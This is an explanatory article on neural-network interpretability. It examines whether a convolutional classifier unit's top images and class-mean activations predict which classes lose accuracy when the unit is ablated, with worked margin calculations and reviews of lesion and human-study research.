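# Can a unit's activations show which classes its removal will harm?

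## Units, visualisations and lesions

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class, such as "bedroom" or "waterfall", from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which classify a picture through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training on labelled pictures sets the numbers they multiply by, called weights. A reader learns very little from looking at millions of weights. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, therefore often examine a network's small components, called units, one at a time.

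Researchers usually find out what a unit is for by looking at pictures. They collect the images for which the unit's output is highest and, if these all show beds, for example, label it a bed unit. The pictures alone do not show whether the network would do worse on bedrooms without this unit. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, illustrate the problem with a unit that activates on trees. The match may be a spurious correlation, or the unit may have a causal role in the network's answers. To find out whether it has a causal role, researchers remove the unit and test the network again.

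Most of these removal experiments use convolutional neural networks, which dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers, a newer design, took over in 2021, according to *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025).

### From pixels to class scores

AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet recognition challenge in 2012, takes in an image as a block of numbers, with 227 by 227 pixels and three colour values per pixel. Its first layer contains 96 filters, each a block of weights measuring 11 by 11 by 3. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies every pixel value by the weight at the same place, and adds up the 363 products and a constant called the bias. It then shifts the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation. The course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* calculate the number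 of positions along each side as (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55, so each filter produces a map of 55 by 55 numbers. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative number in the map with zero. The resulting map shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs, and how strongly.

Later convolutional layers repeat the procedure on the stack of maps from the previous layer, and pooling layers in between shrink the maps. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained this architecture on pictures of scenes and list its dimensions in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. The fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 maps of 13 by 13 numbers, which pooling reduces to 6 by 6. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons follow. A fully connected neuron has one weight for every number in the previous layer and outputs a single number.

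The final layer is also fully connected and has one output per class. If $h_1, \dots, h_m$ are the outputs of the layer before it, the score for class $k$ is

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{kj} h_j .$$

Here $b_k$ is a bias and $w_{kj}$ is the outgoing weight from neuron $j$ to class $k$. More output from neuron $j$ raises the score of class $k$ if $w_{kj}$ is positive and lowers it if $w_{kj}$ is negative. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

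A *unit* is either one channel of a convolutional layer (one filter and its whole map) or one neuron of a fully connected layer. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) use the word in both senses in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, but usage varies. The course notes count every position in every map as a neuron, which gives AlexNet's first layer 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 neurons. The same layer has 96 units when counted by channel.

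A unit's *activation* is its output for a given image, which is one number for a fully connected neuron and a map of numbers for a channel. Researchers can't rank images by a map, so they first reduce it to a single value. Morcos and colleagues take the map's average when they compare classes, while Bau and colleagues take its peak when they test whether a unit distinguishes aeroplanes from other objects. If a channel's map for an image of a room has one very high value, at a lamp in the corner, the image ranks high by peak and perhaps quite low by average.

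### What people inspect

A unit's *maximally activating images* are the images in a dataset that activate it most. To find them, a researcher runs the whole dataset through the network, records the unit's activation for each image and ranks the images by activation. According to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), researchers commonly study the top nine.

A photograph of a bedroom contains a bed, but also walls, a window and a lamp, so researchers often highlight the active region to show viewers which of them goes with the activation. Bau and colleagues enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and highlight the positions above a threshold, which they set so that the unit exceeds it at only 1% of all positions across all images. In one of their examples, the highlighted patches fall on the heads of all the people in the picture.

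Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used a slower method that alters the image itself. They made about 5,000 copies of each top image, covered a different patch of 11 by 11 pixels in each copy, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. Units in the pooled fifth layer of their scene network could in principle depend on a square 195 pixels wide, but the region that affected their activation averaged about 72 pixels wide. They then cropped each unit's 60 top images to such regions and asked workers on an online platform to name the common theme.

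A *synthetic feature visualisation* comes from no dataset. The researcher starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step as

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x},$$

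where $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ the unit's activation and $\eta$ the size of the step. For a convolutional layer one can maximise the activation at a single position or over the entire channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, chose the channel for most of their images.

Without constraints, the optimisation tends to produce noisy patterns that resemble nothing in a photograph. Researchers constrain it by penalising fine-grained noise, by shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps, or by allowing only images that a separate model of natural pictures could generate. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation is worth the extra trouble because it separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause. If every photograph of a bed in the dataset also shows a pillow, researchers cannot tell from the images that activate the unit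 most which of the two drives it, whereas an optimised image could contain just one. However, optimisation generally yields one extreme example per unit, while a dataset can supply examples at every level of activation.

Both kinds of picture remain in use. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed participants a synthetic visualisation, nine highly activating photographs and heatmaps of the active regions on one screen. They studied transformers, and instead of single units they used features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a longer list of simpler components.

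*Mean activation per class* is a table of numbers. For each class, the researcher averages the unit's activation over all the images of that class, so that a network with 365 classes yields 365 averages per unit. Morcos and colleagues compress the list into an index of class selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}} .$$

$\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class where it is highest, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean over all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit's mean activation is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. A unit with a mean of 3.0 on bedrooms and 0.5 over all other classes has an index of 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71.

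The class with a unit's highest mean activation can differ from the class of its top images. In a set of 73,000 images, the top nine are roughly one image in 8,000, whereas a class mean also includes the many images on which the unit is only moderately active. A unit's top nine images could all show youth hostels even though its mean activation is higher for bedrooms.

### Lesions and accuracy drops

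A *lesion*, or ablation, removes a unit's contribution from a trained network without retraining. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) set only the unit's weights and bias to zero, so that it outputs zero for every image. If the unit is a channel, its whole map becomes zero. This is a zero lesion. Some researchers instead use a mean lesion, which holds the unit's activation at its average over a dataset.

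A lesion measures how much the original network depended on the deleted units, so the network must not be retrained before it is tested. Engineers who compress networks routinely delete many units and then train the rest until accuracy recovers. The recovery shows that the network can learn to work without those units, even if it originally depended on them.

After the lesion, the researcher runs held-out images (images not used in training) through the network and compares its answers with those of the intact network. The *overall accuracy drop* is the accuracy on all the images before the lesion minus the accuracy after it. The *class accuracy drop* is the same difference for the images of one class. A lesion can also turn wrong answers into right ones, so a class drop is a net figure, and it is negative if accuracy on the class rises.

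When all classes have the same number of test images, the overall drop is the plain average of the class drops. Take $K$ classes with $n$ images each. Let $c_k$ be the number of images of class $k$ that the intact network classifies correctly, and $c'_k$ the number after the lesion. The class drop is $d_k = (c_k - c'_k)/n$. For the overall drop $D$ one adds up the lost images and divides by the total number of images:

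$$D = \frac{\sum_k (c_k - c'_k)}{nK} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_k \frac{c_k - c'_k}{n} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_k d_k .$$

With unequal classes the average would be a weighted one, and large classes would count for more.

Bau and colleagues instead score each class as a two-way problem, the class against all the others, with the two sides balanced so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. Guessing among 365 classes gives 0.27%, so a ten-point loss on one scale is not equivalent to a ten-point loss on the other.

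### The bed unit

Zhou and colleagues (2018) open with the example of unit 115 in conv5 of an AlexNet that they trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. They described the unit as selective for beds, based on the nine images that activate it most, with the active regions highlighted. Removing it lowered the network's accuracy on the validation images from 50.6% to 50.4%, so the unit seems unimportant if judged by overall accuracy alone.

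The class drops give a different impression. Accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on "bedroom" by 15. The averaging formula explains how such losses can disappear from the overall figure:

$$\frac{23}{365} \approx 0.06 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{15}{365} \approx 0.04 \text{ points}.$$

Together the two classes account for about 0.1 of the 0.2 points. Even a lesion that reduced a class from perfect accuracy to zero would lower overall accuracy by only 100/365, or 0.27 points.

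Zhou and colleagues report 200 validation images per class, or 73,000 in all. Bau and colleagues give 100 per class for this collection, and *Places* (2016), the paper that introduced it, gives 50, but in all three accounts the classes are equal in size, which is all that the averaging requires. At 200 images per class, the network correctly classified a net 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms. An overall fall of 0.2 points is about 146 images, which leaves about 70 for the other 363 classes combined. Because the published accuracies have one decimal place, the true remainder could be anywhere from about zero to about 140, and gains in some classes may have offset losses in others.

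Given only the pictures of unit 115, or only its activations on the whole set of images, could anyone have named "youth hostel" and "bedroom" before the lesion? Zhou and colleagues print the top images, the sorted class drops and samples from the three most damaged classes in a single figure. Their readers see the damage alongside the pictures, and the two classes look obvious in hindsight because both contain beds. A forecaster would not have seen the damage. Beds also stand in hotel rooms, hospital wards and dormitories, and a picture of a bed gives no ranking among them. A viewer might well have put "bedroom" first, although "youth hostel" lost more. Guessing at random would hardly help, since 365 classes form 66,430 different pairs.

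## The inference from a unit's pictures to the classes a lesion harms

Zhou and colleagues regard the bed unit as typical. After lesioning five units in two AlexNets, they wrote that "the most damaged classes match the unit visualization very well". Morcos and colleagues had earlier taken nearly the opposite view. They found that a unit's class selectivity was a poor guide to how much lesioning it reduced their networks' overall performance, and they warned that searching for a unit's optimal input "may be misleading".

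If the match between pictures and damage were reliable, nobody would need to run the lesion. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide the methods of the field into observation-based ones, which leave the network as it is, and intervention-based ones, which alter it and record the effect. Anyone who names the harmed classes from pictures is predicting the result of an intervention from observations alone. The prediction rests on three premises:

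1. The pictures show what the unit responds to across ordinary images.
2. The classes that activate the unit most are the classes whose recognition it supports.
3. The network cannot manage without that support.

For the bed unit, premise 1 means that the unit responds to beds in general, including those that activate it only moderately, and to little else. Premise 2 means that its activity on a bed raises the score of "bedroom" relative to the scores of other classes. Premise 3 means that the walls, the window and the lamp, which other units detect, are not enough for the network to answer correctly. This premise concerns only the trained network. As Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a lesion removes a unit that was present during training, so it cannot show whether a network has to learn such a unit.

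Leavitt and Morcos also list assumptions that pictures of single units may encourage. One is premise 1, that the picture is representative of the unit's behaviour. Another, that the unit is responsible for a clearly delineated part of the task, combines premises 2 and 3. It is better to keep these two premises separate because they depend on different numbers in the network. A third assumption is that the unit is representative of the whole network, but a forecast about one unit's lesion does not require it.

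Researchers who produce such pictures have acknowledged this gap. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), feature visualisation helps to show what a network detects, but not how it combines these detections into a decision. In a Google Research blog post about the article, under the same title, the team wrote that its pictures from the previous year had left out how neurons "actually connect to what the network does in practice".

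### The effect of a zero lesion on the margin

The connection is easiest to calculate for units that feed directly into the class scores. Take an image of class $c$ that the network classifies correctly. Let $h$ be the unit's activation on this image, and let $w_c$ and $w_j$ be its outgoing weights to class $c$ and to a rival class $j$. Each score is a sum with one term per unit, so setting the unit to zero subtracts $w_c h$ from the score of $c$ and $w_j h$ from the score of $j$. If $m_j$ is the lead of $c$ over $j$ before the lesion, the lead afterwards is

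$$m'_j = m_j - (w_c - w_j)\,h .$$

Removing the unit makes the network misclassify the image if $(w_c - w_j)h$ exceeds $m_j$ for at least one rival. The rival that meets this condition is usually the strongest one, whose $m_j$ is the margin. But a weaker rival can overtake the strongest one if the unit had been lowering the weaker rival's score.

Damage therefore depends on the activation, the outgoing weights and the margin. Pictures give information only about the activation, and that information is incomplete because a page of photographs normally shows the order of the top few activations but not their size.

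The formula is exact for the 4,096 neurons in AlexNet's last hidden layer. It is also exact for the last convolutional layer of the networks in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), which average each channel's map and compute every class score as a weighted sum of the averages. In such a network $h$ is the average of the map. One can read the weight from the network's parameters or recover it by differentiation. If $A_{xy}$ is the value at one of the map's $Z$ positions, raising it slightly raises the average by only $1/Z$ as much, and so, as *Grad-CAM* (2016) derives,

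$$w_c = Z\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_{xy}} .$$

Unit 115 is further from the scores, and its output first passes through two fully connected layers. The same three quantities still matter, but the unit has no fixed weight to "bedroom", because the ReLUs in those layers switch on or off depending on the rest of the image. Its influence on the score therefore differs from image to image, and researchers can only estimate it from gradients or measure it with a lesion.

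### When the most active class is the most damaged

For a class that the unit favours over its rival, the condition for losing an image can be rearranged as

$$h > \frac{m_j}{w_c - w_j} .$$

An image depends on the unit if its activation is above the threshold on the right-hand side. Inferring damage from activations means comparing $h$ between classes and ignoring the threshold. This is valid if the thresholds are about the same in every class, because classes with higher activations then have more images above the threshold and lose more accuracy. If the thresholds differ, a class with moderate activation and a low threshold can lose accuracy while the most active class does not.

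There is a reason to expect activations and weights to go together. In the usual form of training, each training image changes the outgoing weight to class $k$ by

$$\Delta w_k = \eta\,(y_k - p_k)\,h ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $p_k$ is the probability the network currently assigns to class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct class and 0 if not. A bedroom that activates the unit strongly pushes the weight to "bedroom" up, and a kitchen that activates it pushes that weight down. A unit that is active mostly on bedrooms should thus end up with a positive weight to "bedroom", as premise 2 requires. But the push also shrinks as $p_k$ approaches 1. If other units already identify bedrooms with confidence, this unit's weight to "bedroom" may stay small however active it is on them, and the margin is likely to be wide as well. Such redundancy can defeat premise 3 even when the other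 two premises hold.

Leavitt and Morcos argue that if selectivity for a feature is necessary, a lesion should lower accuracy on images with that feature in proportion to the unit's selectivity for it. By the formula above, a lesion lowers an image's margin in proportion to the unit's activation, provided that the weights stay fixed. Accuracy need not fall proportionally, because an image counts as correct until its margin reaches zero. Removing a unit could halve the margin of every bedroom image without changing whether any of them is classified correctly. A failure of proportionality would therefore not show that the unit is irrelevant to the class.

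### Negative weights and classes that gain

The formula depends only on the difference between two weights, so if a unit adds the same amount to every class score, removing it changes no answer.

A lesion can correct an error even when the unit's weight to the correct class is positive. Suppose a unit has an outgoing weight of 0.5 to "bedroom" and 0.8 to "hotel room", and its activation is 10 on a photograph of a bedroom. The network misclassifies the photograph because "hotel room" leads "bedroom" by 2 points. A zero lesion takes 5 points from "bedroom" and 8 from "hotel room", so "bedroom" now leads by 1 and the network classifies the photograph correctly. In general, a zero lesion corrects the classification of an image of class $c$ that the network had assigned to class $r$ if $(w_r - w_c)h$ is greater than the lead of $r$ over $c$ and no other class then has the highest score.

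A negative weight makes this more likely. If the unit lowers the "kitchen" score whenever a bed is visible, removing it helps with the occasional kitchen in a one-room flat. Removing the unit can also harm a class to which it has no weight. Suppose its weight is 0 to "hospital room" and −0.5 to "kitchen". If its activation is 10 on a picture of a hospital room, it lowers the "kitchen" score by 5 points. Removing the unit restores those 5 points, so the picture is misclassified if "hospital room" had led "kitchen" by less than 5.

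Zhou and colleagues report that each of their lesions slightly benefited a few classes with no meaningful relation to the unit. The formula can explain this. When two classes are nearly tied on an image, a very small change in their scores can switch the prediction, so removing a unit can cause gains and losses wherever it is slightly active, whether or not the image resembles the unit's top pictures.

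### An example with four classes

Suppose a network distinguishes four classes, A, B, C and D, and all images of a class are alike. One unit has an activation of 10 on A, 6 on B, 1 on C and 0 on D. Its outgoing weights are 0.5 to A and B, and 0 to C and D. The table gives each class's margin before and after the unit is removed, with the strongest rival in brackets. A negative margin means that the network gives the wrong answer.

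| Class | Activation | Outgoing weight | Margin before | After zero lesion | After mean lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 8 (C) | 3 | 5.125 |
| B | 6 | 0.5 | 2 (C) | −1 | 1.125 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 4 (A) | 4.5 | 2.375 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 (A) | 1 | −1.125 |

A zero lesion makes the network misclassify only class B. It lowers A's margin by (0.5 − 0) × 10 = 5 points, from 8 to 3, so the network still classifies A correctly. B's margin falls by only (0.5 − 0) × 6 = 3 points, but this takes it from 2 to −1, and the network now assigns every image of B to C. C's margin grows by half a point because the unit had been adding that much to the score of its rival, A. D's margin doesn't change because the unit was already inactive on D.

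The unit's maximally activating images all come from A, so a viewer would wrongly name A as the harmed class. The unit does support A, because it has a positive weight to A and supplies 5 of A's 8 points of margin. But its activation on A is 10, well below the threshold of 8/0.5 = 16. Removing the unit harms B instead, because its activation there is 6 and the threshold is 2/0.5 = 4. So premise 3 fails for A, and premise 1 fails because the pictures leave out B. A full table of activations would include B, but B would still come second in it.

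The mean lesion holds the activation at $a$ = (10 + 6 + 1 + 0)/4 = 4.25 for every class. The margin then changes according to how far the activation was from this value:

$$m'_j = m_j - (w_c - w_j)(h - a) .$$

With the mean lesion, the network now classifies images of B correctly, because the unit's activation on them falls only from 6 to 4.25 and B's margin falls by only 0.875. On images of D, the activation rises from 0 to 4.25, which adds 2.125 points to the scores of A and B. D had led A by one point, so the network now answers A. D is the only class this lesion causes the network to misclassify, and it is the only class on which the unit had never been active.

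No constant $a$ gives all four classes a positive margin, because B's margin is positive only if $a$ is above 2 and D's only if $a$ is below 2. The network needs the unit to distinguish the two situations, but the researcher's choice of constant determines which class shows the damage.

### Zero lesions and mean lesions

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm. Deletion removes information about the image that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, so the network processes the image as if it were a different one, or processes a combination of signals that never occurred in training. The loss of D under the mean lesion is a clear case of spoofing, because a unit that was silent now contributes to the scores of A and B.

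The usual argument for the mean is that zero can be the more unusual value. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that a zero may be highly unusual at a given point in a network and so act as a strong signal. If the aim is only to withhold a unit's value from the later layers, the mean is the most general estimate of that value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise describes zero as arbitrary, with no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. Both papers define components more broadly than units in an image classifier, and the argument is weaker for a unit that ends in a ReLU, because zero is often its normal output when its pattern is absent. In the four-class example, the unusual value is the mean, 4.25, which the unit never produces.

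Li and Janson suggest a third option, the constant that does the least damage on average. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the image can do better, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from different constants and cannot be lower than the smallest of them. They tested the method on GPT-2-small, a language model, which had to complete a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the loss from the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss from a zero lesion and 33.0% of the loss from a mean lesion. In that task, most of a typical component's apparent importance under a zero or mean lesion therefore came from the replacement value. The components were attention heads and whole blocks of a transformer, so the percentages may not hold for single channels of a convolutional network.

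Experiments disagree on which of the two common lesions is harsher:

- Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of channels from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Mean lesions were significantly more damaging than zero lesions, and they used zero for the rest of their work.
- *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) could not reproduce this in general. The result varied with the activation function, the form of regularisation (the measures against overfitting during training) and the order in which neurons were removed.
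- In language models, researchers usually regard zero as the more aggressive choice, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024). With zero lesions, that study had to keep more components to preserve performance.

The margins after a zero lesion and a mean lesion differ by $(w_c - w_j)\,a$, so the two lesions agree when the mean activation $a$ is close to zero. Results from language models fit this. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the performance drops from the two lesions. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in Llama, Mistral and three other models, whose mean activations were close to zero, and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means often differed clearly from zero. A ReLU unit in an image classifier never outputs a negative number, so its mean is above zero unless it always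 outputs zero. For these units the two lesions are different interventions, and a forecast can be right about one and wrong about the other.

### What activations can rule out

Complete activation data can identify images that a zero lesion will not affect. If a unit outputs zero at every position on an image, setting it to zero leaves the next layer's input unchanged. Every later layer then computes the same results as before, whatever its function, so the class scores for that image stay the same.

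This puts a limit on the class accuracy drop. Let $q_k$ be the share of the test images of class $k$ on which the unit is active anywhere. Only those images can change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so

$$-q_k \le d_k \le q_k .$$

If the unit is inactive on every image in a class, the drop is zero. If it is active on 10 of the class's 200 images, the drop is at most 5 percentage points. Conversely, the 23-point drop on "youth hostel" means that unit 115 was active on at least 23% of the youth hostel images.

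The top nine images do not support such a conclusion, because they show only that the unit's activation on every other image is no higher than on the ninth. The unit could still be quite active on those other images. In the four-class example, B and D are both missing from the top images, yet the unit's mean activation is 6 on B and 0 on D. A researcher who has the class means can tell them apart. With a ReLU, a class mean of zero implies that the unit is inactive on every image of the class, because no negative values can cancel positive ones.

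Many units output zero much of the time. *Network Trimming* (2016) measured the percentage of zeros in the output of each neuron in VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers, and found 631 neurons with more than 90% zeros. The paper concludes that removing such neurons does little harm to overall accuracy. But a high percentage of zeros does not rule out harm to single classes. In a network with 365 equally large classes, a fully connected neuron that outputs zero on 90% of the images could still be active on every image of 36 classes. A channel's zeros may also be spread over the positions of its map, so a channel that is active in a small corner of every picture has mostly zeros, but its removal could still harm any class.

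The result also fails if the lesion does not leave silent units silent. A mean lesion is the obvious case, as D showed. Batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel's values to a standard mean and spread, can cause the same problem less visibly. In a trained network it usually turns the filter's result $z$ into

$$\gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread stored during training, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift. If a researcher sets the filter's weights and bias to zero, $z$ is zero for every image, but the channel's output is $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sigma$. With $\mu = -2$, $\sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the channel outputs 2 at every position of every image, including images on which it used to be silent. Zhou and colleagues lesion units in this way, and some of their networks contain batch normalisation.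 If they left the normalisation constants in place there, those lesions set channels to a constant other than zero. Morcos and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the activation itself instead of the weights.

A lesion can also affect images on which the unit was inactive if a later normalisation layer recalculates its averages on each batch of test images. Removing the unit changes the activations for the images on which it was active, which shifts the batch averages and alters the scores of the other images.

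A unit that can take negative values may matter even to the classes where its activation is lowest. If it outputs −3 on one class and 5 on another, the class at −3 ranks last by activation, but a zero lesion raises the unit's output there by 3 and may well change the network's answer. An average of zero over a map or a class doesn't show that the lesion will have no effect there, since positive and negative values may have cancelled. A sigmoid unit's output is always strictly between 0 and 1, so it is never zero, and its activations cannot strictly rule out harm to any class.

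## Whether the pictures show what a unit responds to

If a unit responds to several things, its top images can all show the strongest trigger, as they all showed class A in the four-class example. Premise 1, that the pictures show what the unit responds to across ordinary images, is then false.

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, describe a unit of this kind in a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, that classifies Places365 scenes. The unit is number 1255 of the channel averages from which the network calculates its class scores. The researchers generated five pictures of each of several concepts and averaged the unit's activation over each set of five. The average was 1.46 for weightlifting, 0.88 for pool tables, 0.72 for dumbbells and 0.06 for chocolate sauce. It was only 0.10 for "bar" and 0.11 for "flat surface", which are visual details that pool tables and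 weights might share.

Ranking images by activation can almost completely hide a unit's weaker trigger. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a unit responds only to gyms and games rooms. We have 200 pictures of each, and the unit's mean activation is 10 on gyms and 6 on games rooms. The activations for each set are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The top nine gym pictures are the top 4.5% of gyms, with activations above about 13.4. Only about one games room in 9,000 would exceed that, because it is 3.7 standard deviations above the games-room mean. The top nine images would therefore include an average of 0.02 games rooms. Even the top 60 would include only about one, although the unit's mean activation on games rooms is 60% of its mean on gyms.

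Automatic checks on the example images also miss a second trigger if none of the images show it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes one such check, a "polysemanticity" score that measures whether a set of example images contains several distinct meanings.

### Units that look like object detectors

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared the images that most activated each unit with images from the rest of its activation range. They recorded activations in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly. They examined 233 channels of conv5 and about 5,000 neurons of the two fully connected layers after it, fc6 and fc7.

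Most photographs that activate neuron 1199 of fc6 are not of Monarch butterflies, even though its top images make it look like a Monarch detector. Monarchs make up 59 of its top 60 images, and its class selectivity index is 0.92. Those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the data, and the neuron outputs exactly zero on 72 others. It is active on about 125,000 photographs, and at most 1,169 of these are Monarchs.

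A zero lesion cannot affect the 72 Monarchs on which the neuron is inactive, but it could make the network misclassify any of the 125,000 photographs on which the neuron is active. Nearly all of those photographs show something other than a Monarch, and the top 60 images do not indicate which other classes are at risk.

Gale and colleagues also looked for the activation threshold that best separates Monarchs from everything else. They maximised a quantity called informedness, which is the share of Monarchs above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. The neuron reached 0.82. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above this threshold were not Monarchs, and they conclude that the neuron is no Monarch detector. (Their counts imply a slightly lower share, at most about 98.7%.)

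The figure sounds worse than it is because only one photograph in 580 is a Monarch. An informedness of 0.82 means that at least 82% of Monarchs exceed the threshold. Given the 72 silent cases, at most about 12% of the other photographs can exceed it. Twelve per cent of 720,000 would be more than 80,000 photographs, far more than the number of Monarchs. The neuron's activation is therefore good evidence about whether a photograph shows a Monarch, even though Monarchs account for very little of its activity.

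A high class selectivity index also doesn't show that a neuron responds to only one class. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons examined had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had top-60 images of which more than 90% came from a single class. The index can be high because a neuron is inactive on most classes, even if dozens of classes activate it almost as much as its preferred class does. For example, a neuron might have a mean activation of 10 on its preferred class, 9.9 on 50 other classes and 0 on the remaining 949. Its mean over all the other classes is about 0.5, so its index is 9.5/10.5, or about 0.9.

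These measures test whether a unit detects one of ImageNet's own classes. A unit that responded only to wheels, and to every wheel, would score badly on all the measures, since buses, tractors and bicycles all have wheels. The bed unit would score badly too, because beds appear in several kinds of room. The results are therefore much weaker evidence against detectors of parts or features than against detectors of whole classes. Gale and colleagues accept that neuron 1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

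Gale and colleagues examined three units that an independent method had labelled as bus detectors. That method compares a unit's activation map with hand-drawn outlines of objects and assigns a label if the overlap exceeds 4% of the combined area. ImageNet has three classes of bus, so they could plot buses against everything else. Buses activated the units more than other images did on average, but none of the three units reached the level at which 75% of the top images come from one class.

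### What viewers learn from the pictures

Gale and colleagues also showed people a panel of 100 synthetic images generated for each unit and asked whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common. Five or six people judged each of 3,299 panels. If at least 80% of a panel's judges answered yes, the researchers compared the name the judges gave with the class of the unit's top photograph and with the class on which its mean activation was highest.

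| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Name fits the top photograph | Name fits the class with the highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

In the output layer, where each unit stands for one class, the pictures worked well. In the hidden layers they rarely produced a name, and the name often did not match the activations. For unit 183 of conv5, people answered "dogs" and the top photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor". Someone using the pictures to forecast which classes removing this unit would harm would name entirely different classes than someone using the class means.

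The 0% for conv5 is based on only about 11 units. Participants also had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, a shape or a texture, so many "no" answers may come from units whose pictures clearly showed stripes or fur.

Asking people to predict something they have not seen is a better test of understanding. For *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and had to choose the copy that activated it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

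The network was Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The units came from two branches in each of nine layers. The published results identify each unit only by its layer and branch, which suggests 18 units in all. The experiment had 323 online participants, and the analysis covers 50 for each kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also did every trial, as experts.

| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
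|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Synthetic and natural | 67% | 68% |
| Natural, blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The pictures helped a little. If people either know the answer or guess, an accuracy of $p$ means that they know it in $2p - 1$ of the trials, which is 34% with synthetic or natural images and 20% with no reference images. People without references presumably relied on what looked important in the photograph. This works fairly well, since always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have given an accuracy of 63%.

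Synthetic images had no advantage over photographs, although Olah and colleagues argued that synthetic images isolate causes better. Accuracy was high for a few units, close to chance for most and clearly below chance for one. It tended to be higher when the two covered squares had very different effects on the unit's activation.

The participants in this experiment predicted how changing an image alters a unit's activation, not how removing the unit alters the network's accuracy, which also depends on the outgoing weights and the margins. The 67% therefore applies only to premise 1, and only to part of it, because every test photograph came from the top of the unit's activation range.

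People do better when they see examples of both high and low activation and only have to decide which of two new photographs activates the unit more. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 130,000 answers of this kind. To try to predict which units people find easy, the researchers measured how sparsely each unit is active and how sharply its activation map peaks, but neither was meaningfully related to people's scores.

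Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, found a predictor in the images themselves. They replaced the participant with a program that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. For each new photograph $q$, the program calculates $d(q)$, its average similarity to the high-activation examples minus its average similarity to the low-activation examples. If $q^+$ is the photograph with the higher activation and $q^-$ the one with the lower, the probability of a correct choice is

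$$p = \sigma\big(c\,[\,d(q^+) - d(q^-)\,]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability and $c$ is a constant fitted to 5% of the units with human scores. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such pairs.

Across 767 units, the automatic scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores. Noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The researchers also tested the program on new units, picking the 42 with the highest automatic scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks. As predicted, 236 new participants found the high-scoring units easy and the low-scoring units hard.

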